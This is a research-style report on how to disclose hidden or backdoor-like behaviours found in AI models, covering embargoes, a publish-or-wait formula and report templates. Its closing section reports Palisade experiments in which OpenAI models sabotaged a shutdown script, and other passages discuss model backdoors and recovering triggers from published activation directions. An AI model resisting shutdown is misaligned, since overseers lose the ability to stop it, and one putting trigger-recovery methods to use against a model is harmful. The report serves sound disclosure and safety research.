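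Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and by more if no patch was ready. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.6% fall is $600 million, so a vendor has a financial reason to ask for time until it has a patch. The delay helps users if the vendor spends it writing one. An unexplained feature in an AI model may never have a patch, so the model's developer has a reason to keep asking for time. The study is old, and investors may react differently to odd behaviour in a model, but the incentive is probably similar.

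Users gain from an early warning only if they can act on it. A company that calls a model through an API can switch to another within days. But a hospital that bought scheduling software built on a derivative of that model may not know which model the software uses, so the same warning is almost useless to the hospital.

### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

The best evidence on how vendors respond to publicity comes from software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security news site, to measure how long vendors took to release patches. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

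If a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day rises from 1% to 2.5%, its chance of releasing one within 45 days rises from 36% to 68%.

Simple averages can hide the effect of publicity on repair times. If finders report the worst flaws privately and vendors patch those first, private reporting will look faster even if publicity speeds up every repair. Arora and colleagues therefore had to account for severity, and they found that vendors did respond faster to severe flaws. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, so a researcher who expects the developer to ignore her has a reason to involve a coordinator.

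Publicity helps attackers too. An earlier working paper, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004), found that vendors reacted quickly to instant disclosure but that attacks also became more frequent. This supports setting deadlines, since a vendor who expects publication in 45 days may feel much of the same pressure before publication alerts attackers.

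These results apply only partly to AI models. Publicity can push a developer to make changes it already knows how to make, such as editing a system prompt, adding a filter or restoring an earlier version, but it can't make anyone discover why a feature exists. It may even encourage a superficial fix, because the quickest way to end bad press is to train the model on the exact prompts in the news.

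### How often others find the same flaw

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often a second person finds the same flaw, and their estimates differ widely.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined about 200 exploits from a private stockpile covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits used software flaws that the vendors didn't know about. After 90 days, outsiders had found only 0.87% of the flaws, as CyberScoop reported. The figure was 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. These are probably underestimates, because the study could count a second discovery only if it became public. It would have missed discoveries that a criminal group or another government kept secret.

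Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from several vendors and found that 12.7% were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. In those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, so someone else found at least 6% of the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android flaws in that month.

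The second study is the better guide for a researcher choosing a deadline. Many people hunt for bugs in Chrome and Android, often for bounties, and they resemble the people who would examine a popular model. A stockpile contains flaws that its owners chose partly because nobody else seemed likely to find them. Even so, both studies suggest that in 2017 a flaw would usually have stayed private through a 45-day embargo.

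### AI bug finding and shorter embargoes

That has changed in software. In March, wtarreau (2026) wrote in *Significant raise of reports* that the Linux kernel's security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, and duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Kernel developer greg k-h (2026) saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs reported to Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes one bug reported eleven times in six weeks.

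Project maintainers and AI companies have responded by shortening their deadlines:

| Organisation | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop | 90 days | 30 days for flaws reported from 1 August 2026 |
| Anthropic, when it reports flaws in others' software | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest |
| Linux kernel | Private reporting | Finders must treat flaws found with AI as public, but keep the working demonstration private |

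*Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects different models to increasingly find the same flaws. The company will turn to a coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30. It still plans to negotiate longer periods when a fix requires changing an internet standard or when the software is hard to update. A flaw in a model's weights resembles those cases. The policy applies only to flaws Anthropic finds in other people's products.

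GNOME's reasons for shortening its 90-day disclosure window had less to do with attackers. Michael Catanzaro, who ran its security tracking, noticed that maintainers either fixed a valid flaw within a few weeks or left it until the deadline, so most of the 90 days achieved nothing. He thought the kernel's approach was too harsh on maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026).

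The Linux kernel developers base their rule of immediate publication on experience. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* states that several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day. A contributor to *Documentation*, a mailing-list thread about the rule's wording, objected that just because anyone could find a flaw doesn't mean that people have found it. On this view, immediate publication draws attention to a flaw that few people knew about.

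Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, goes further than the kernel developers. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he argues that confidentiality and embargoes matter much less now that attackers can ask their own language models to find flaws. He thinks the hard part is working out which candidate flaws are real. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) replies that speed can't replace a process based on human trust.

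Dirty Frag, a Linux kernel flaw, shows how an embargo can fail. Hyunwoo Kim reported it to the kernel's security team in spring 2026 and agreed to keep it private until 12 May. The fix was public, as is normal for Linux, and Kim hoped nobody would notice what it was for. According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), someone did notice and posted about it. Kim then published on 7 May, five days early and before all the patches were ready. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that the breach was accidental. These accounts don't prove that AI caused it, but a language model can read every public code change and pick out the ones that look like security fixes, so such fixes will get harder to hide.

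Bagnall points out that AI also strengthens one argument for coordination. If attackers can turn an announcement into a working attack within minutes, it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. Such fast attacks make careless publication more dangerous, even though rediscovery by others makes secrecy less useful.

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers independently rediscover features inside models. The rate could be high where many researchers run the same public tools on the same popular weights. A feature that shows up in four of a tool's five training runs, as the American exceptionalism feature did in Llama, will probably turn up again for anyone who uses that tool. An arbitrary secret phrase is harder to find, and even contestants who knew that Jane Street's models contained backdoors had trouble finding the triggers by brute force. The shipping feature falls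 between the two, because a logistics firm comparing models might well ask about that company by name.

### A rule for weighing publication now against waiting

The formula below compares the drawbacks of publishing today with those of publishing D days from now, for a researcher who will publish eventually. It is this report's own illustration, not part of any disclosure policy, and its numbers are invented.

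| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Probability that the finding is real and harmful |
| h | Harm per day to users who have had no warning |
| D | Length of the wait in days |
| x | Harm from attackers who learn the trigger from the publication |
| s | Share of x that waiting would avert, mainly because the developer fixes the problem first |
| c | Cost of a false accusation |
| r | Share of c that waiting would avert, mainly because the developer explains the behaviour |

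She should publish now if

q·h·D > q·s·x + (1 − q)·r·c

The left side is the harm that an immediate warning prevents. The right side is what waiting prevents, which is some of the attacks if she is right and some of the damage to the developer if she is wrong. When hD is greater than sx, she should publish now if q exceeds

q* = rc / (hD − sx + rc)

When hD is smaller than sx, she should wait however confident she is, because attackers would do more harm than the warning prevents.

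Suppose h = 2, D = 45, x = 40, s = 0.5, c = 100 and r = 0.8. An immediate warning saves users 90 units of harm if the finding is real. Waiting saves 20 units if the finding is real and 80 if it is not. The threshold is 80 / (90 − 20 + 80), or 0.53, so she should publish now if she is at least 53% sure. She can estimate q, the probability that the finding is real, from the checks described earlier, such as fresh prompts and independent repetition.

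| Situation | Values that change | Publish now if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 0.53 |
| No fix is possible | s = 0 | 0.47 |
| Developer doesn't respond | s = 0, r = 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Warning leaves out the trigger | x = 4 | 0.48 |
| Warning leaves out the trigger and accuses nobody | x = 4, c = 50 | 0.31 |
| The same warning, but too vague for half of users to act on | x = 4, c = 50, h = 1 | 0.48 |
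| Only a quarter of users can act on a full warning | h = 0.5 | 0.97 |

The calculation assumes that warned users can protect themselves, and the last row shows how much the result depends on this assumption. If most people use the model through products they can't change, a public warning helps few of them, and an attacker who reads it can still target them all. The researcher should then focus on the hosts and the makers of those products, who can add a filter privately.

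Silence from the developer lowers the threshold more than anything else in the table. A developer that won't answer is unlikely to fix the model or explain the feature, so there is little reason to wait. She could still use the time to run more tests, so r falls to 0.2 rather than zero.

If a fix is impossible, the threshold falls only from 0.53 to 0.47, because most of the benefit of waiting comes from avoiding a false accusation. If there is a one-in-three chance that attackers find the trigger themselves during the wait, s falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 and the threshold falls only from 0.53 to 0.51. If those attackers also harm users during the wait, h rises and the threshold falls further. The 2026 argument over software embargoes is almost entirely about attackers, since a working exploit leaves little doubt that the flaw exists. For an unexplained finding in a model, doubt about the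 finding itself is often the better reason to wait, and faster bug finding doesn't remove that doubt.

Short waits also look better than long ones. A one-week wait does users only 14 units of harm. Suppose that in a week the developer can give an explanation that averts half the harm of a false accusation, but can avert only a tenth of the attacks. The threshold is then 50 / (14 − 4 + 50), or 0.83. A researcher who is 70% sure should therefore wait a week, although in the starting case the same confidence would rule out a 45-day wait. She can then decide again using whatever the developer has told her.

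Whether to publish at all is a separate question. If the alternative is that users stay unwarned for a year, publishing is worthwhile when

365·q·h > q·x + (1 − q)·c

With the starting numbers, that holds for any q above about 0.13. A researcher with a 15% chance of being right could therefore justify eventually publishing a carefully worded disclosure, but not publishing today.

For the shipping feature, the daily harm is modest and the trigger is of little use to criminals, so h = 0.5 and x = 5 are more reasonable. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for publishing at once is 0.80. She knows that the effect is reproducible but is less certain that it does real harm outside her tests, so she might put q at 0.7. That is below the threshold, so she should wait. If the developer hasn't answered after two weeks of reminders, she has about 30 days left and little to gain from waiting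 longer. The threshold then drops to 20 / (15 + 20), or 0.57, and she should publish.

### Warnings that leave out the trigger

The kernel's rule for flaws found with AI is a working example of a partial warning. The finder describes the problem in public, mentions that a demonstration exists, and sends the demonstration privately to any maintainer who asks.

Such warnings are riskier than they used to be. Anil Madhavapeddy found that his own AI agents could locate an exploit when he told them only roughly what it was about. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument, and Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes him as concluding that a rumour may be enough for attackers.

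A warning that withholds the trigger works better the harder the trigger is to guess. Suppose a researcher announces that a coding model writes insecure code after a certain nonsense phrase. An attacker who has only the announcement faces a very long search, because the phrase could be almost anything. But if she announces that the model writes insecure code for groups the Chinese government dislikes, anyone can quickly list the likely names. In the shipping case, the people who most need the warning are those asking about one company, and she can't tell them they are affected without naming it.

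A useful partial warning tells people what to do without revealing the trigger. A researcher could advise programmers to run a security checker on all code from the named model, or advise businesses to compare its delivery estimates with a second source. Both precautions work even if the reader can't identify the problem. Careful users should take them anyway, which makes it easier to give the advice before the finding is certain.

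### The unilateralist's curse

The rule so far is for a researcher who alone knows about a finding. Often several people know, because colleagues have repeated the work or others have found the same thing independently, and any of them can publish without asking the rest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation. When each member of a group can act alone, it takes only the most eager member to act, so mistaken action becomes more likely as the group grows.

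Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that ten researchers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. As with leaks, the risk grows with the number of people involved.

To bring the group's chance of a mistake back down to 10%, each member would have to cut their own to about 1%, which means requiring a higher estimated benefit before publishing. Suppose the true net benefit of publishing is −1, and the errors in each person's estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78. A person deciding alone who publishes whenever their estimate is above zero will be wrong 10% of the time. In a group of ten, each person should publish only if their estimate is above 0.8.

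Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest that members of a group share their evidence and decide together, or agree to follow the majority. For a model finding, the simplest version is to consult everyone known to have it, then let a coordinator choose the disclosure date. Anyone with reason to think that others declined to publish should ask why before going ahead.

The 65% figure is too high if the researchers tend to make the same mistakes. Ten people who run the same tool on the same weights and read the same blog posts will often be right or wrong together. If their errors were identical, the probability would stay at 10%. The curse is worst among people who disagree for unrelated reasons.

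Requiring everyone's consent creates a bias toward secrecy, by the same arithmetic. If publishing would do good but needs the consent of ten people, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the probability that at least one blocks it is also 65%. Embargoes often work this way, since the finder, the developer, a coordinator and several hosts may all have to agree on a date. Self-interest also affects these errors, because the developer usually gains from refusing.

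Mistaken silence is also harder to correct than a false alarm. The developer and outside experts can test a published claim and say if it is wrong, but when a group keeps a real problem quiet, nobody outside can point out the mistake. Several people had noticed the possible backdoor in Dual_EC before Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 talk but hadn't publicised it, while users depended on the generator.

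The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to consult others, but it doesn't justify giving any one party a veto. A fixed deadline deals with both biases fairly well, because it prevents an impatient finder from publishing on the first day and a reluctant developer from delaying forever.

If ten honest researchers have found the same trigger, attackers may well have found it too, so secrecy offers less protection. A researcher who learns that others have found it should consult them quickly and expect to agree on a shorter wait before going public.

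### Findings published without notice

Two findings from before 2026 show what happens when people publish at once, and in both cases the developer's response is easy to date.

| | Anomalous tokens | Grok's searches for Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | During about two months of research before the post | 10 July 2025, a day after the model's launch |
| Publication | 5 February 2023 | 10 July 2025 |
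| Developer's change | ChatGPT fixed by 14 February | Prompt changes announced on 15 July |
| Time from publication to change | 9 days at most | 5 days |

A language model represents each token it can read as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were sorting the embeddings of OpenAI's and related models into clusters when they noticed some very odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", near the centre of the whole set. They asked the models to repeat these strings, which should be trivial, and got evasions, insults and unrelated words. ChatGPT, for example, repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". They published the results in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, which does not mention any earlier warning to OpenAI.

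To an outsider, this looked a lot like a backdoor, because a meaningless string set off strange behaviour that no user would expect. The likely explanation was mundane. Many of the strings were the usernames of people who count to ever higher numbers on a Reddit forum. The names appeared often enough in one collection of text to get their own tokens, but the models then saw too little of them in training to learn what to do with them.

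Rumbelow and Watkins were right to publish. Private notice would have changed little. OpenAI could have fixed ChatGPT before the publicity, but hardly anyone typed those strings by accident and an attacker had little use for them. Copies of the open-weight GPT-2, which uses the same tokens, couldn't be recalled in any case. OpenAI could perhaps have explained the behaviour sooner, since it knew how it had built its list of tokens, but publication led many people to test the strings and help trace their origin. Rumbelow and Watkins also described the behaviour as a failure and didn't accuse OpenAI of planting it, so c was close to zero.

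**Grok and Elon Musk.** xAI, Musk's AI company, launched its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025. The next day, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's view before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the test and described it in *Grok* (2025). He asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. It searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

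Willison asked the model for its system prompt and found no instruction to look for Musk's views. Rather than accuse Musk of ordering the behaviour, he wrote that there was a good chance it was unintended. He guessed that the model knew Musk owned xAI and reasoned from there. On 15 July xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model, having no opinion of its own, had looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company changed the system prompt to tell the model to rely on its own analysis, and published the new text.

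A private report would not have kept this behaviour secret, because Grok showed its searches to the user and several people had noticed them within a day. Giving xAI a few hours' notice would have been fairer, because the company could have explained itself in the first wave of coverage. Waiting 45 days would have left users unaware of whose opinions they might be reading, and xAI would have been under less pressure to explain the behaviour publicly.

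Both developers acted within days, which is consistent with the patching studies. But two cases are weak evidence, and both problems were easy to fix. xAI only had to edit some text. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT, but Rumbelow and Watkins noted on 14 February that they could still get very strange behaviour from other models in OpenAI's developer tools.

**A case from 2026.** The rule supports the earlier judgement that Cohere should have given Alibaba a few working days to reply. Unlike Grok's searches, the uploads were so rare that few users would have noticed them soon, so Cohere had little reason to fear that someone else would publish first. Attackers could do almost nothing with the news, so x is close to zero. Cohere therefore had to weigh a few days of harm to unwarned users against the harm of a false accusation. With h = 2, waiting four working days does 8 units of harm. If a false accusation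 would do 100 units of harm and Alibaba's answer averted even 40% of that, the threshold for publishing at once would be 40 / 48, or 0.83.

Cohere had good evidence that the attempts were real. But q also requires that they were harmful, and they could still have been a harmless habit learned in training. Cohere could have told its own customers straight away to block the model's network access, without judging Alibaba's motives, and held the public report until the end of that week.

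## Writing the report and following it up

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the behaviour, and other readers need to know which claims the researcher has tested and which she only suspects. One report can serve both if she states each claim separately and leaves sensitive details out of the public version.

### What a usable report contains

A report needs to give the model's version, its mode and how it was accessed, as well as its name. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which Anthropic offers in several families, versions and modes, through its website, its API and other companies' products. Developers also told them that reports need to include the user's location, because local laws differ. For open-weight models, the equivalent details are the checksums of the weight files, the numerical precision and the software used to run the model.

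A short report on the shipping feature might look like this. The names and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Example-8B gives more wrong delivery estimates when a prompt names Norvane Shipping. Cause unknown. |
| Model and access | Example-8B-Chat 1.2, from the developer's own download page; local copy, 16-bit precision, standard chat template, no system prompt. Checksums attached. |
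| Steps to reproduce | Run the attached script on the 400 attached prompts, first with Norvane's name and then with a rival's. The finder has kept back 100 more prompts for checking a repair. |
| Size of effect | Wrong estimates in 155 of 500 answers about Norvane (31%) and 60 of 500 about rivals (12%). Difference 19 percentage points, 95% interval 14 to 24. |
| Intervention | With the feature removed, 65 of 500 answers about Norvane were wrong (13%). Removing three unrelated features made no clear difference. |
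| Search | The finder looked at about 300 features before this one. All figures come from prompts written afterwards. |
| Ruled out | Chance, a faulty chat template, quantisation, a copy altered by a third party |
| Still open | Angry customer reviews in the training data, poisoned web text, a deliberate choice by someone with access to training. The base model is not public, so the finder could not test it. |
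| Confidence | The effect is reproducible: 97%. The feature causes most of it: 85%. It harms users outside these tests: 70%. Somebody planted it: no estimate. |
| Who knows | The finder and one colleague, who repeated the test with new prompts |
| Question for the developer | Which training examples mention Norvane, and who added them? |
| Dates | Sent 11 January 2027. Planned publication 25 February 2027. |

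Giving one confidence figure for the whole report would be a mistake, because readers would apply it to the most alarming claim. The researcher may use a private estimate of how likely it is that someone planted the feature deliberately when she decides whom to tell. But that estimate is mostly a guess, and if she printed it, a journalist could quote it as a finding.

### The ESP32 "backdoor"

The ESP32 is a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip from the Chinese company Espressif, which had sold a billion of them by 2023. On 6 March 2025, the Spanish security firm Tarlogic announced in a press release that it had found a "backdoor" in the chip that could infect millions of devices. The story spread after the news site BleepingComputer reported it, according to Elektroda's *There was no "Backdoor" in the ESP32, only undocumented commands were found* (2025).

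Tarlogic found commands that Espressif had never documented, some of which read and write the chip's memory. The word "backdoor" suggested that a stranger could use them. Jain (2025), in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, replied for Espressif that nobody can send them over Bluetooth or the internet unless the device has another security hole. In most products, only software already running on the chip can send them, and that software has full control of the chip anyway. Less commonly, a separate computer controls the chip over a wire, and an attacker who had taken over that computer could use the commands. Another researcher, Xeno Kovah, pointed out that makers such as Texas Instruments and Broadcom build similar commands into their Bluetooth chips, according to Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025).

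On 9 March Tarlogic added a note to its release saying that "hidden feature" was a more appropriate term than "backdoor". It still maintained that the commands could help someone hide a backdoor or attack a supply chain. That narrower claim is defensible. Espressif denied any real threat but removed access to the commands in a software update by May.

The correction didn't fully undo the damage. Tarlogic's own page still says near the top that the chip "has a backdoor", and Espressif complained that some media outlets had not amended their coverage. Tarlogic could have avoided this by using the wording in MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), the finding's entry in the CVE list. MITRE wrote that the chips "allow 29 hidden HCI commands" (HCI is the interface between Bluetooth software and the radio controller), rated the severity at 6.8 out of 10, and recorded that an attacker needs physical access.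 Neither Espressif nor Kovah said anything that contradicts that description.

### A variable called _NSAKEY

In 1999 Andrew Fernandes, chief scientist at a small company called Cryptonym, found two cryptographic keys in the security code of Windows NT 4. Windows used them to check that Microsoft had approved an add-on encryption package. One had the variable name _NSAKEY. *NSA Backdoor in Windows Crypto API found* (Webster, 1999) reported the resulting accusation that Microsoft had installed a "back door" for the National Security Agency in every copy of Windows sold.

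The evidence was the name and a second key with no obvious purpose. Microsoft answered that the second key was a backup in case an intruder compromised the first, as reported in ITPro Today's *Are There Back Doors in Microsoft's Operating Systems* (1999). Microsoft said the name referred to the NSA's role in reviewing encryption software for export. Outsiders couldn't tell from the code who held the private half of the key, which was the question that mattered.

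Microsoft then handled the follow-up badly. The journalist Duncan Campbell wrote that it had offered to resolve the remaining questions and then "put up a brick wall" (Campbell (2000), in *Microsoft offer to resolve "questions about NSA_key"*). A refusal to answer isn't evidence of a backdoor, and nobody has substantiated the accusation.

People who study model features are especially likely to repeat this mistake. A Microsoft programmer at least chose the name _NSAKEY, but a feature's label comes from whoever found the feature or from another language model. If the researcher labels her feature "sabotage of Norvane", the label is only her interpretation. A neutral label such as "active on Norvane's name" is safer, particularly in charts that people may copy without the surrounding text.

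### A scale of terms

The terms below run from the weakest claim about cause to the strongest.

| Term | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained conditional behaviour | Fresh prompts, fair controls and an outside repetition show that the output changes with a certain input | Odd answers from an API model |
| Learned conditional behaviour | The developer's original weights show it without the host's filters or system prompt | DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong |
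| Suspected backdoor | A specific sign that someone could have planted it, such as matching poisoned text on the web | Dual_EC in 2007 |
| Deliberate backdoor | Documentation, training records, or concealment with no reasonable innocent explanation | Gaperon's language-switching phrases; xz |
| Deliberate backdoor by a named party | Evidence of who made the change and on whose orders | None of the model findings described so far, apart from those that developers documented themselves |

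How much harm a feature could do is a separate question from what caused it. Gaperon's phrases are a deliberate backdoor but hurt nobody, while an accidental habit of writing insecure code could hurt many people. The report should therefore describe the harm in its own sentence and not use a stronger term for the cause to make the harm sound worse.

CrowdStrike's "kill switch" label belongs in the fourth row, but the company's evidence supports only the second. The shipping feature also belongs in the second row, because the researcher tested the original weights on her own computer. She could title her report "Example-8B gives wrong delivery estimates when a prompt names one company".

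A report worded this cautiously can still be hard for a developer to ignore if it describes the harm concretely, even without any claim about intent. For example, if a model writes less secure code for Tibetan groups, a customer has a good reason to stop using it.

Phrases such as "could be used as a backdoor" are a poor compromise because they apply to nearly any powerful function, and headline writers tend to shorten them to "backdoor". Tarlogic used almost those words in the body of its release. Shumow and Ferguson's list of what they were not saying about Dual_EC is much harder to misquote, and a report on an AI model can include a similar list.

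### What to withhold, and the cost to replication

The public version may need to leave out three kinds of detail.

Withholding a working exploit usually hinders other researchers least. If a trigger makes a coding model write insecure code, they need the trigger and a way to measure how insecure the code is, but not a finished attack on a company that used the model.

Withholding the trigger itself is a much more serious omission, because nobody else can test the claim without it. Smaller omissions, such as CrowdStrike leaving out the rate for each phrase, can also make a replication hard to interpret.

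Activation directions look harmless because they are only lists of numbers, but they can reveal the trigger. Anyone with the weights can run a candidate text t through the model and calculate

a(t) = max over positions i of d · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the model's activation at position i and d is the published direction. For the shipping feature, someone could score 10,000 company names this way and sort the results, which would take minutes on one graphics card. If the researcher used a publicly available sparse autoencoder, the feature's index number reveals just as much. Directions are less revealing if the trigger is something nobody would think to test, and Qin and colleagues failed to recover realistic triggers from a model's internals. Still, a researcher who withholds the trigger should normally withhold the direction too.

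A partial release can include the size of the effect, the controls, the results for names that did nothing, and the test script with a blank where the trigger goes. It should also give a date for releasing the rest, so that readers don't have to trust the finder indefinitely. In the shipping case, she can publish everything because the trigger is of little use to criminals.

### Verifiers and commitments

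If the researcher withholds the trigger, she can let a few outsiders check it privately. She could give each verifier a list of 20 company names without saying which one is the trigger. The verifier runs the test on all 20 and reports which name, if any, stands out. Someone guessing would pick the right name one time in 20, and two verifiers guessing separately would both pick it one time in 400. Because the verifiers don't know which name is the trigger, they also can't grade the answers it produces more harshly.

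The agreement with each verifier should keep the trigger confidential but leave the verifier free to publish a verdict, including a negative one. The researcher can also invite the developer to nominate a verifier, which makes it harder for the developer to dismiss the result.

To prove anything with the sealed record she made before contacting the developer, the researcher has to release the whole archive. She can avoid this by splitting the archive into k parts, such as the trigger, the prompts and the results, and adding a different long random string nᵢ to each:

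cᵢ = SHA-256(nᵢ ‖ partᵢ)

C = SHA-256(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ … ‖ cₖ)

She publishes only C at first. Later she can release the results, their random string, and the codes for the other parts. Anyone can then recalculate C and confirm that the results belong to the original record, while the trigger stays secret.

The random strings are essential because if she published the SHA-256 code of "Norvane Shipping" alone, anyone could calculate the code for every name in a business directory and look for a match.

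Commitments can also mislead, because someone could seal 100 different guesses about a model and open only the correct one. A finder who wants credit for a correct prediction should publish all her commitments in one place, so that readers can count the ones she never opened.

### After sending the report

If the developer doesn't reply, it may have missed the report, so the researcher should send reminders that repeat the publication date and try a second address. If she still hears nothing, her public report should give the dates of her messages and state that she received no reply. It shouldn't say that the company ignored the warning, because she doesn't know whether anyone there saw it.

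If the developer says it cannot reproduce the finding, the researcher should ask how many answers it collected and which version, precision, chat template and system prompt it used. With wrong-answer rates of 31% and 12%, the developer needs about 70 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it tried only five prompts about Norvane, there was about a 16% chance that all five answers would be correct even if the finding is real. If the developer runs a large test with the same files and finds nothing, the researcher should suspect her own setup and postpone publication until the two sides have exchanged raw outputs.

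**An unannounced change to an API model.** If the shipping behaviour were in an API model instead, the developer could change the model without telling anyone, and the finder would notice only if she had kept testing. She could send the same 200 prompts about Norvane and 200 about rivals every day, and save the model identifier returned with each answer.

At the usual 5% threshold, 45 independent daily tests have about a 90% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At a 0.1% threshold the chance is about 4%, and each day's test would still detect a full repair, from 31% to 12%, more than nine times out of ten.

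If the answers about rivals also changed, the developer probably released a general update. If only the answers about Norvane improved, a targeted fix is more likely, and she should run the prompts she kept back to see how far it extends. Either way, she can write that the behaviour stopped between two dates. Calling the change a secret patch would require evidence about what the developer did and why.

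**A benign explanation.** She should be able to test an innocent explanation. If the developer blames angry customer reviews, the model should show a similar effect for other companies with many angry reviews, and the developer should be able to say roughly how many reviews of Norvane are in the data. If the explanation holds up, she should thank the developer and include the explanation in her report. Norvane's customers would still be getting wrong estimates, so the finding may be worth publishing as an ordinary flaw.

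### Preserving evidence and issuing corrections

Besides the model files and raw answers, the researcher should keep the seeds, the chat template and her software versions. For an API model, she needs the complete requests and replies, with timestamps. She should also keep the tests that found nothing, because they are her best defence if someone later accuses her of choosing only the alarming results.

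If she has to correct the report, she should put the correction at the top, with its date, the old and new wording, and the reason. If she edits the report silently, readers can't tell which version a news story relied on. She should send the correction to everyone who received the original, including journalists and any database that recorded the finding, and check headlines, captions and web addresses as well as the text. MITRE's entry for the ESP32 links to two addresses for BleepingComputer's story, one containing "undocumented-backdoor-found" and the other "undocumented-commands-found".

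A correction should also state what has not changed. If the cause turns out to be innocent but the reported error rate is still correct, readers who see only the word "correction" may conclude that the whole finding was false.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Other researchers can re-examine a public finding, as happened in a dispute over experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when told to "allow yourself to be shut down".

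When Palisade announced its first results, some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allows the shutdown can't finish its problems. The team tried clearer wordings, and resistance fell but didn't disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished. The team wrote that it couldn't say for certain why the models did this, and published its transcripts and code.

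Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment from the transcripts, before Palisade had shared the code, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the one that led to the shutdown, a stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* gives these results:

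| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The team also read Gemini's reasoning from the cases where it had been told to comply and didn't, and 89% of them included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but did not rule one out.

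Palisade's clearer wordings had reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, so the two teams appeared to disagree. DeepMind's researchers ran Palisade's wordings in their own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's. This is a good way to settle a failed reproduction, because it showed that wording explained at least part of the difference without invalidating either team's results.

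A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, later repeated both tests on o4-mini using Palisade's code. According to BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts and in none with DeepMind's. This is a small test of one model, but it supports both teams' measurements.

One of Palisade's researchers replied that Palisade had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive, and agreed that a drive to complete the task explained much of it. That is a broadly fair account of the original post. The post considered a survival drive and reported more resistance when a model was told it would "never run again", but warned that this result was hard to interpret. The researcher also said that DeepMind's key instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tried.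 He argued that researchers can always find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so finding one doesn't show why the behaviour occurred.

He accepted that the same objection applies to prompts that produce a behaviour. He thought readers were right to ask how hard a team had searched before finding an alarming result, and said that Palisade had found this one on about its second attempt. Readers would have had fewer questions if the original post had included this, which is why the model report above has a line about the search.

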